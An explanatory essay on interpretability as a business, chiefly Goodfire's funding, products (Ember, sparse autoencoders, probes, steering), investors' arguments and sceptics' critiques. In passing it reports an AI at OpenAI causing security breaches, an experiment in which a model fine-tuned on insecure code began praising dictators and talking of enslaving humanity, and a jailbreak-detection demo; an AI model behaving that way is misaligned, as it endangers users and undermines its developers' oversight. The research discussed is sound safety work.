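# Interpretability as a venture-scale business

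## What interpretability companies sell and who has funded them

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts. Engineers don't choose these numbers individually, so nobody can trace a chatbot's odd answer to its cause the way a programmer traces a fault in ordinary software. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer the computation piece by piece call their work *mechanistic* interpretability. Until recently, they worked almost entirely in universities, non-profit groups and the research departments of AI companies.

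Since 2024 a few startups have tried to sell interpretability. The best funded is Goodfire, of San Francisco, which has announced about $207 million of investment in three rounds. Investors who put in that much need the company to become very large, and whether interpretability can support a company of that size depends on who will pay for it and how much.

### Reading and changing a model from the inside

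A shop's customer-service chatbot might receive the message "Hi, it's Maria Lopez, my parcel never came, please ring me on 555-0142." The shop would want to catch the name and phone number before its software logs the message.

The language model behind the chatbot splits the message into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each list has 8,192 numbers. The list for "555" presumably contains some trace of the fact that it is part of a phone number, because the model can answer questions about it.

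Looking at individual entries does not help much, because a network represents more concepts than the list has entries, and each entry helps represent many unrelated things (researchers call this superposition). The useful unit is a *feature*, a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name, such as "phone number" or "complaint about a delivery".

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to find such patterns. It takes the list of activations, *x*, and tries to rebuild it as a sum:

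*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction for one feature, each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present at this token, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt list while keeping all but a few of the *f*s at zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. With luck, one of the few features active on "555" responds to phone numbers wherever they appear and to little else.

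This procedure doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should find, so someone has to read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and guess at a label. Companies usually give this job to another language model because there are thousands of features. The SAE also never rebuilds the list exactly, so its features leave out part of what the original model computed.

If the shop already knows what it is looking for, a *probe* is simpler. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect one property. The shop's engineers would collect messages in which people have marked the names and phone numbers, record the model's activations *x*, and fit weights *w* and a bias *b* so that the score *w*·*x* + *b* is high on the marked tokens and low on the rest. Running the probe then takes one short multiplication per token, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model.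 But a probe detects only the property it was trained to find, while an SAE might reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

Both of these methods only read the model's activations, while *steering* alters them as the model runs to change its behaviour. The simplest way is to add a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to the activation *x*, giving *x* + α*d*. With a negative α on a feature for repeating contact details, the chatbot should be less likely to repeat Maria's number to her. If α is too large, the model starts to produce nonsense, so steering requires tuning α.

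All these techniques need access to a model's activations. A company that rents a closed model through OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard API can only send and receive text, so it cannot probe or steer the model. The possible customers are therefore organisations that train their own models, use open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), or rent models from a host that gives them access to the activations. Goodfire began as such a host.

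### Goodfire's three rounds

Startups sell shares to investors in rounds. A *seed* round pays for a founding team and a first product, a *Series A* for turning the product into a business, and a *Series B* for expanding it, though the labels are loose. Each round sets a price for the whole company. The *post-money valuation* is that price including the new money, so an investor who pays $150 million at a post-money valuation of $1.25 billion owns 12 per cent. Venture funds expect most of the companies they invest in to fail or return very little. If a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of twenty startups, a company that triples in value returns only $15 million, while one that grows twentyfold repays the whole fund. Funds therefore look for "venture-scale" businesses, meaning ones that could become enormous, and a sound firm with modest profits can disappoint them.

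Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup Ho had founded, and McGrath came from Google DeepMind, where he had helped start the interpretability team. Six months before Goodfire's founding, Ho had argued on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about the dangers of AI, that for-profit organisations might grow far faster than non-profits and so bring more people into safety work. In line with that argument, Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

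Goodfire announced a $7M seed round two months after it was founded (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). It announced a $50M Series A in April 2025 (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*) and another round in February 2026 (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Some of the others | Valuation Goodfire published |
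|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures | none |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Wing | none |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo, Lightspeed, Eric Schmidt | $1.25 billion |

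Goodfire did not specify whether its $1.25 billion valuation includes the $150 million it raised. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes the company as "now valued" at $1.25 billion, which fits a post-money figure. The new investors hold 12 per cent if the valuation is post-money and a little under 11 per cent if it is pre-money.

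Existing investors led both of the company's later rounds. Menlo Ventures took part in the seed round and then led the Series A, and B Capital took part in the Series A and then led the Series B. Their decision to invest more after seeing the company from the inside is some evidence in its favor. But both already had stakes to protect, so the price in each round is weaker evidence of the company's value than a price set by a new investor would have been.

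Anthropic attracted the most attention of the investors in Goodfire's $50 million Series A. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* cited a report that this was Anthropic's first investment in another startup. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, puts Anthropic's investment at $1 million, or 2 per cent of the round. Anthropic has a famous interpretability team of its own, so its endorsement was probably worth more to Goodfire than the money.

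No further round had been reported by mid-November 2026, so February's price is still the last at which investors are known to have bought Goodfire shares. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to IT之家's account of the same report, people familiar with the talks said that a senior OpenAI manager had proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The companies reached no purchase agreement, and Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. The proposed price comes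 from anonymous sources and was never paid, and a buyer in an emergency may value a team of specialists well above what their sales would justify.

### Ember, and what came after it

Goodfire launched its first product, Ember, on December 23, 2024. Ember was an API to two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which Goodfire hosted. Other companies already sold access to the same models, but Ember also let customers see and edit the features that Goodfire's SAEs had found.

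Goodfire's *Quickstart*, the guide for new customers, walks through the steps. A developer starts by creating a "variant", a personal copy of the model's settings, and then has to find the features that matter. There were three ways to do it:

- describe the wanted behaviour in a sentence and let the software choose the features and their strengths (Goodfire called this Auto Steer);
- search the feature labels by meaning;
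- supply two sets of example conversations, one good and one bad, and ask which features tell them apart.

The developer could then turn a feature up or down, or attach a condition to it. In the guide's example, the model becomes funnier whenever it talks like a pirate and stops its answer if the pirate features rise above 0.75. With "phone number" in place of "pirate", the same few lines of code would stop the shop's chatbot while it was reciting Maria's details. A developer could also export the feature values and train a classifier on them.

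SiliconANGLE's report on Goodfire's Series A, *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025), also described a more ambitious use, in which a company building a support chatbot could make an open model more efficient by finding and removing the parts the chatbot did not need.

At the launch, Goodfire showed work that was closer to a demonstration than a finished product. Its team built a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no tests, to classify the mood of financial news using just three features ("partial ownership stakes," "gradual improvement," and "business expansion"). It was right 75 per cent of the time, which is striking for so few features but poor for a bank that could buy or train an ordinary text classifier for the same job. Goodfire suggested, based on what it called "initial testing", that classifiers like this might be faster and cheaper than the usual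 methods. In another demonstration, its team made a model harder to *jailbreak* (trick into answering harmful requests) by detecting the pattern of a jailbreak and strengthening the model's feature for refusing.

Goodfire charged by usage. During the closed trial, its *Trial Pricing* listed $0.18 per million tokens for the smaller model and $0.88 for the larger. Contrary Research later reported $0.35 and $1.90, roughly double. At the later prices, if Maria's message and the chatbot's reply total 200 tokens, a million such exchanges would cost the shop $70 on the smaller model or $380 on the larger.

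Contrary Research also reported that Goodfire limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer running at that limit nonstop for a year would use about 26 billion tokens and, at $1.90 per million, pay about $50,000. Goodfire may have lifted the limit for customers who asked, and the limit probably reflects how much computing power the service needed. Still, a company selling on those terms would need a great many customers running nonstop before the income mattered to a venture fund.

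Goodfire named as early users Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, and Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which both test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In November 2024, a month before the launch, more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon. By August 2025, according to Contrary Research, hundreds of researchers were using Ember and the number of tokens passing through it was nearly tripling every month. Contrary Research gave no starting figure, though, and at two dollars per million tokens, traffic from researchers can triple several times and still bring in very little revenue.

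Goodfire also gave away part of its product, the SAEs that Ember ran on, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Anyone with the hardware and time could then rebuild the core of the service, so Goodfire was left charging for the convenience of hosting, search tools and automatic feature selection.

Goodfire did not mention Ember when it announced its Series B in February 2026. According to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of programming interfaces, the company has folded the work into a newer platform, Silico. Ember is very likely no longer a separate product that developers can sign up for and pay for by the token.

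Its successor is what Goodfire calls a "model design environment", software for examining a model and its training data, changing the model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. Goodfire's researchers operate it together with the customer. It has two main purposes. One is what Goodfire calls *intentional design*, using interpretability to guide what a model learns during training. The other is scientific discovery, finding what a model trained on, say, DNA has learned that scientists do not yet know. Goodfire says it works "deeply and selectively" and was looking for "a few select design partners". The partners it named include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. SiliconANGLE listed Prima Mente, a startup with a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, among Goodfire's first customers. Under the November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, Goodfire's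 researchers will work inside OpenAI.

The change has both a benefit and a drawback for investors. One contract of this kind could easily bring in more revenue than a year of Ember at maximum use. But each contract takes time from scarce and expensive researchers, and a firm that has to hire as fast as its sales rise grows more like a consultancy than a software company. How well the business scales depends largely on how much of the work the platform can eventually do without those researchers.

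### The other startups

Goodfire's rivals are small. Tilde, founded in 2024, had raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures by August 2025, when Contrary Research surveyed the field. That is less than a twentieth of Goodfire's total. Tilde's first product, Sieve, was a set of tools for controlling a model's behaviour in fine detail with SAEs. It was very similar to Ember and came out a week earlier. By the time of the survey, Tilde had switched to building infrastructure to spread the cost of training interpretability models, such as systems for generating and storing the enormous quantities of activations needed to train an SAE. Within about a year of launch, neither company was still centring its business on these products.

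Reticular, also from 2024, specialised in protein language models from the start. It trains SAEs on these models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as a chatbot's model learns from text. It worked mainly on ESM2-3B, the model underneath ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Reticular's team built tools for viewing the features and showed that steering could change a predicted structural property, such as how much of the protein is exposed to the surrounding water, without changing the input sequence. A drug company might pay for that kind of control, but someone would still have to make the protein to find out whether the prediction was true.

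Wisent, founded in 2025, had raised between £250,000 and £500,000 from Entrepreneur First and Transpose, according to Contrary Research. It chose a low-cost approach that doesn't use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its software compares a model's activations on two small sets of examples, one of wanted behaviour and one of unwanted, and uses the difference to detect or correct the unwanted behaviour. A customer could have a filter for personal data running within minutes. The customer would not get a catalogue of everything else the model represents, which Goodfire's larger funding pays for, but many customers may not need one.

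Three more companies took other approaches. Guide Labs trains its own language models with an architecture that passes their predictions through labelled concepts, which leaves less to reverse-engineer afterwards. Martian sells a router, software that sends each request to the language model it expects to give the best answer for the price, and studies how models work in order to improve those predictions. Leap Labs has changed its business most clearly. It started with tools for explaining what image classifiers had learned, and by 2025 it offered scientists a system that trains models on their data and uses interpretability to find patterns they had not noticed. Those customers pay for findings about their own field, which interpretability helps to produce.

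## The investors' case that every model builder will need these tools

Ember was the centre of Goodfire's business for about a year, and several of the investors who funded it then funded its successor. They expect AI models to spread into work where mistakes are expensive, and the people who build those models to need a way of seeing inside them, whatever form the tool takes.

### What the investors expect

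Deedy Das, who took a seat on Goodfire's board for Menlo Ventures, starts from the way models improve. In Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), he cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that breakthroughs in AI come from applying more computing power. Das adds that models become more opaque as they grow, while people hand them more and more decisions. He asks whether readers would be comfortable on a plane if they didn't know how its autopilot behaved, and says he wouldn't be. AI models will be everywhere, he concludes, and "we will not be comfortable with letting black boxes govern our lives". (A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't.)

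The "we" in that sentence is the public, who wouldn't buy Goodfire's tools themselves, just as passengers don't buy autopilots. Their discomfort earns Goodfire money only if it leads companies to buy the tools. Das was more specific about customers in Goodfire's announcement of the same round, saying the company would help enterprises "truly understand, guide, and control their AI systems".

In Goodfire's seed announcement, Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed, which led the round, called the company's tools a "fundamental primitive in AI development". A primitive is a basic operation that other programs build on, such as saving a file or encrypting a message. Most developers who encrypt messages have never studied cryptography. If interpretability became a primitive, Goodfire's market would likewise include developers with no interest in how neural networks work.

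Other investors reasoned from what customers had told them. Chesley (2025), in *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire*, wrote that his firm, Work-Bench, kept hearing large companies and researchers complain that models are black boxes and that engineers often have to judge their performance by trial and error. Yan-David "Yanda" Erlich of B Capital, which led the Series B, had been chief operating officer at Weights & Biases, whose software records the settings and results of each training run so that engineers can compare them. In the funding announcement that SVDaily published, Erlich said he had watched thousands of teams track their experiments this way without being able to understand why their models behaved as they did, and he called closing that gap "the next frontier".

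Of these investors, Erlich offers the best evidence of demand, because the teams he describes were already using an outside company's tools. But those teams kept building models even though they lacked explanations. A problem that thousands of customers put up with may be a large unmet demand, or it may be a nuisance they would not pay much to remove.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, compares today's AI to steam engines before thermodynamics. Engineers got more power out of early engines by enlarging the boiler and raising the pressure, and some engines blew up. Thermodynamics later showed them how to build safer and far better engines. Ho thinks AI companies are still at the earlier stage, making models more powerful by making them bigger, without a comparable science of how they work.

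Roelof Botha, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that people had made good use of medicines and simple propulsion long before they understood the chemistry or physics. Ho conceded that the steam engine had already started the Industrial Revolution and that developers could get "really, really far" by treating AI as a black box. He maintained only that they could not design models intentionally without looking inside them.

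The history of the steam engine is less encouraging for investors than for engineers. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the founding work of thermodynamics until 1824, so mine owners bought engines without that science for more than a century. Once it was published, anyone could read it, and the money was in building better engines. Interpretability could likewise prove indispensable to AI while most of the profit goes to the companies that sell the models.

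### Anthropic's part

Anthropic, one of those companies, is among Goodfire's backers. Menlo Ventures (2024) announced the Anthology Fund on July 17, 2024, as a $100 million partnership with Anthropic to invest in young AI companies. Das describes the two firms as leading the fund together, but Anthropic says the money is Menlo's. Startups in the fund get access to Anthropic's products and research, and $25,000 in free credits for its models. The fund was set up to back five areas, including "trust and safety tooling."

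Goodfire's seed round came a month after the launch and was among the fund's first investments. Goodfire was also the first company in the fund to raise a full Series A. The fund had backed more than 30 companies by August 2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025). Everything Startups' *Menlo Ventures*, a profile of the firm, puts the total since then at roughly $250 million across more than 60 companies.

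Menlo says that when its first investment in a company is small, it usually aims to lead the next round as the company proves "product-market fit", meaning that customers clearly want what it sells. Menlo led Goodfire's Series A less than four months after Ember launched, which is very little time to prove that. In his account, Das gives at least as much weight to the team as to sales. Besides McGrath, he names Lee Sharkey, who pioneered sparse autoencoders for language models, and Nick Cammarata, who helped start interpretability research at OpenAI.

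Anthropic also invested in the Series A directly, separately from the fund. It was Anthropic's first investment in another company. In Goodfire's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black boxes into systems that people can understand and steer, and described it as a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly. That is a reason to want the research to succeed, but Amodei did not predict that Goodfire would make money. Anthropic reportedly invested $1 million, so it had little money at stake either way.

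Menlo's endorsement and Anthropic's are not independent of each other either. Newcomer reports that Menlo has invested in Anthropic repeatedly since 2023 and led its Series D in 2024. Everything Startups values Menlo's stake at about $14 billion, far more than Goodfire's entire $50 million round. Menlo says the Anthology Fund makes some investments because they benefit Anthropic strategically. It doesn't put Goodfire in that group, and leading a round suggests commercial interest. Still, Menlo had reasons to please Anthropic that an unconnected investor would not have.

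Goodfire's announcement of its Series B does not mention Anthropic. Its list of investors ends with "and others", as does the longer list in SVDaily, which separates existing investors from new ones. Anthropic may be among the others, or it may not have invested this time. If it did not invest, that would not mean it had sold its shares, only that it now owned a smaller fraction of the company. The Information still described Goodfire as "Anthropic-backed" when it reported the company's talks with OpenAI.

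In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes jobs, in finance for example, because nobody can set firm limits on the errors a model might make and a few errors could do great harm. In some fields the obstacle is the law. Lenders must be able to explain their mortgage decisions, and they can't explain a decision by a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. On this view, AI companies lose sales because their models are opaque, and whoever makes the models understandable opens up new markets.

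### Ho's argument for a for-profit company

In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, published in December 2023, Ho (2023) argued for doing safety work in for-profit companies because they can raise venture capital, while a non-profit's growth is limited by donors' generosity. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) He admitted that any one venture-backed company has a fairly low chance of success. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* adds that, in the longer term, successful safety companies will produce skilled employees with the money to fund further projects.

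An Apollo Research employee, whom Ho addresses as Marius, warned in reply that a company set up to test the most advanced models because they are the most dangerous could drift from that purpose. Only a few organisations build such models, while many businesses with ordinary ones would pay for tests of their own applications. Investors and growth targets would pull the company towards those businesses, and each step would be easy to justify at the time. Another commenter answered that safety work is so short of funding that for many people the alternative to a for-profit company is a day job and research at night. Ho agreed with Marius that the business model has to match the mission.

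This exchange is about whether safety researchers should want investors. Investors also need a reason to fund the research, which depends on customers, and Ho said less about them. Interpretability software was one of eleven business ideas in his post, and he noted that the field was still at a very early stage.

### From opaque models to a profitable company

For Goodfire's investors to be right, six things have to be true:

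1. AI models are opaque.
2. Their opacity costs someone money.
3. Whoever loses the money has a budget for fixing the problem.
4. They buy the fix from an outside company.
5. They choose interpretability over other remedies.
6. The seller keeps a good part of the price as profit.

An investor can doubt each of these six claims and still have good reason to invest. Suppose each has a 60 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all six are true is then 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent, which is roughly the break-even point for a bet that pays either twenty times the stake or nothing. At 80 per cent each, the chance is 26 per cent and the bet is well worth making. At 50 per cent, it falls below 2 per cent. Whether the investment makes sense therefore depends on small differences in confidence about the weaker claims.

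Hardly anyone disputes that models are opaque. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Those numbers support the first step in the investors' argument, but they also show how little of a model's contents the tools had identified by 2025.

The investors also argue that opacity is costly, but with weaker evidence. Goodfire's seed announcement cites a McKinsey survey in which 44 per cent of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence from unintended model behaviour. That figure doesn't measure how much the incidents cost or how many of them inspecting the model's internals would have prevented. Amodei's mortgage example is more convincing because it identifies a lender with a reason to pay. If a bank wants to assess applications with a language model but can't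 because it couldn't explain the decisions, the bank loses the savings and the AI company loses a customer. But neither loss appears in anyone's accounts, and Amodei doesn't estimate their size.

The only estimate of budgets comes from Ho, who drew on finance and cybersecurity to guess in 2023 that companies would spend a "mid to high single digit" percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. Menlo put enterprise spending on language models at more than $8.4 billion in mid-2025. If Ho meant 5 to 9 per cent, the whole budget for risk and compliance would have been about $420 million to $760 million. Those sums soon went out of date, because total spending was growing fast (Menlo says it more than doubled in six months). Interpretability would get only part of the money, since it would share the budget with the testing software, monitoring, audits and red-teaming (paying people to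 attack a model to find its flaws) that Ho's post also lists.

A legal requirement would lead companies to budget for these tools more reliably than worry does. Ho thought in 2023 that regulators might eventually demand explanations. Amodei, whose company had just invested in Goodfire, argued against making interpretability tests compulsory yet, because it was unclear what such a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability. That might encourage spending, but it wouldn't require companies to buy the tools.

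Ho's case for buying from an outside company is that a team inside an AI company mostly studies that company's own models, while Goodfire works on language, images and genomes across many architectures and can apply lessons from one to another. He also thinks the field needs a third party's view. Both points are reasonable, but they better explain why an independent laboratory might do good research than why a company with its own team would pay for it.

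In his essay, however, Amodei urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into their own interpretability work and warns them that Anthropic will try to use the technique to gain a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations. A company seeking such an advantage has good reason to keep its best methods to itself. In March 2025, a month before the Goodfire investment, Anthropic said it would spend part of a $3.5 billion funding round on its own interpretability research, according to PYMNTS.

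OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire is better evidence for the investors' case than anything they wrote themselves, because it shows a frontier developer turning to an outside company. But OpenAI may have been drawn to particular people. During the talks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was especially interested in the work of Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A developer that wants a few researchers can hire them or buy their company without becoming a regular customer for its software.

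The investors also say too little about other ways to fix models. Ho argues that the usual ones are unreliable, citing an experiment in which Owain Evans's research group trained a model further, only on insecure computer code, and found that it began praising dictators and talking about enslaving humanity. Training that seems narrow can change a model in ways nobody intended, and looking inside the model might give a warning. Yet on the same podcast Ho said that anyone could remove much of the propaganda from a model by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fairly easily with more training. He also said that Goodfire had not yet managed to make precise edits without side effects, the same fault he finds with the alternatives.

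By the Series B, Goodfire had a stronger result. It had halved the rate at which one language model made things up, using training aimed at specific parts of the model's internal workings. The announcement does not compare this with what ordinary training could have achieved for the same money, which a customer would want to know. The bank could do something even simpler and score applicants without a language model, using a formula in which anyone can see what income and missed payments contributed.

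Customers choose among remedies that work today, so the investors' case also depends on when interpretability will be ready. Ho predicted on the podcast that researchers would "figure it all out" in 2028. In 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Venture funds usually have about ten years to return their investors' money, so on Amodei's schedule the technique might mature just as Goodfire's first backers need to sell.

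None of the investors explains why the seller would keep its profits. Das comes closest, calling Goodfire's team the best in the field and saying that only Goodfire had been able to interpret DeepSeek's R1 model. A company can charge a lot for work that very few people can do, but those people can also demand high salaries or leave, and Goodfire would lose its lead on R1 once someone else analysed the model. Iregbulem's comparison with a primitive doesn't explain it either, since developers get many of their most basic tools, including encryption software, for free. In 2023 Ho expected interpretability software to be open source, with the company charging for security features, support and services.

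## The sceptics' case that the science is too weak or too easily copied

Sceptics doubt that interpretability works well enough for customers to prefer it to other remedies. They also doubt that a company could keep its profits once competitors had read its papers. These doubts are in tension, since competitors have no reason to copy a method that doesn't work, but either one, if correct, would be enough to make the investment fail.

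### Whether anyone can understand a large model

In May 2025, a month after Goodfire's Series A, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott bluntly attacked the field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. They compare a large AI model to the weather. Meteorologists forecast storms without tracing every molecule of air, because the behaviour of such a system comes from countless weak interactions and describing each part explains very little.

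Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large to be captured in an explanation a person can hold in mind. Such a model's parameters fill terabytes, while the explanation would have to fit into a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is roughly a billion times smaller. If so short a summary captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Summaries leave out rare cases first, and those are often the dangerous ones. The shop's engineers might correctly explain how their chatbot recognises almost every phone number and still not foresee what it does with "five double five, oh one four two".

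This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model, but few customers need that. Tracing a single fault to its cause doesn't require explaining the rest of the model.

The sceptics' argument from the field's record is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its decision, but researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set some of the classifier's layers to random values. A Google DeepMind team spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, but the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Buyers seem to have noticed little of this work. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier sceptical essay, says its writer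 had never seen anybody in industry use GradCam, a well-known saliency method.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were supposed to do better, and Goodfire built Ember on them. Three months after Ember's launch, DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving SAEs lower priority. In one of their tests, SAEs were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Scott Alexander describes a wider loss of confidence in 2024 and 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. A customer who pays for a map of a model's features has a problem if another supplier maps the same model and finds different ones.

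Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should get fewer resources, but they still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons at once and uses them to detect or change a model's behaviour, without working out the mechanism. Hendrycks has an interest in this approach because he helped develop it. Wisent sells something similar, and probes and steering don't need a full account of the mechanism either. So their argument is a bigger threat to the expensive part of Goodfire's research than to the industry as a whole.

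### Ho's and Cammarata's answers

Eric Ho gave his view two months later in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He accepts that models are complex systems but points out that biologists have learned a great deal about complex systems with much worse instruments. Biologists measure cells imperfectly and indirectly, while interpretability researchers can read every number in a network, change any of them and rerun the experiment as often as their computing budget allows.

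Ho also thinks models contain more order than their size suggests. Goodfire's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and other researchers found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. He guessed that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full-time, so disappointing results so far might reflect how little work had been done. These points are a reason to fund research, but they don't show that a customer would get a better chatbot, and Ho himself wrote that "success is not guaranteed".

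Nick Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher whose work interested Sam Altman, gave a much bolder answer on October 15, 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claims that the field adopted SAEs to solve a problem that mostly doesn't exist.

His claim is about *neurons*, the small units inside each layer. A neuron computes one number, *a*, from the activations that reach it, and adds that multiple of a fixed direction *w* to the activations that go on to the next layer. All the neurons in a layer together add

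*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ

This looks like the sum that an SAE produces, except that it is exact and the model already contains it. Researchers would have used neurons from the start if they could have made sense of them, but neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped make that neuron famous, now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

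On this view, most neurons have one main function, and many that seem to respond to a jumble of things started with one idea and extended to related ones. Cammarata calls this *recursive generalisation*. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think it responded to a random mixture.

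Some older evidence counts against him. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split some of that model's mixed neurons into narrower features and revealed curve detectors that nobody had found by looking at neurons one at a time. But splitting a neuron's job into parts doesn't prove that the parts are unrelated, since one could also split "V shape" into cats and cars.

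### What the percentages measure

Three figures from Cammarata's work have circulated widely. Two are in his essay, and the Hindustan Times reported the third, which is for the sample of 500.

| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons | Neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, by its most generous measure |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons in a random sample of 500 that he now judges to have one main meaning |
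| Roughly 90% | Qwen3-32B, a much newer and larger model | Neuron *poles* with one main job |

The table's rows measure different things, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not by itself show progress. The 2023 project asked a language model to describe each neuron, then scored how well the description predicted the neuron's activity. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if the description is poor or if how strongly it activates is hard to predict. The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same model but use different definitions of success. That difference could shift the 70 per cent figure far more than sampling error, which is only about four points either way for a sample of 500.

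The figure for Qwen3-32B also differs because Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, called poles. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would therefore count as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons are clean on both sides. Cammarata says the share also depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as "one thing". He gave a number partly because early readers felt lost without one, and he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

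### The reception, and the first checks

Readers at OpenAI were thrilled by the essay. One employee, who posts as roon, thought people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". His colleague Dean Ball was just as excited on the day, but wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows from that. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions on his Substack, thezvi. He called the essay an important but overstated contribution and warned readers against taking the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent at face value.

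Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, said the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The Hindustan Times reported his more serious objection, that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world.

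How much this matters to a business depends on what it sells. The shop can test a phone-number filter on ten thousand messages and count the mistakes, without needing to know what else the neurons do. But a customer who wants to know that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour is paying for the guarantee that Nanda says is missing. The high-stakes customers that investors are counting on are more likely to want that guarantee.

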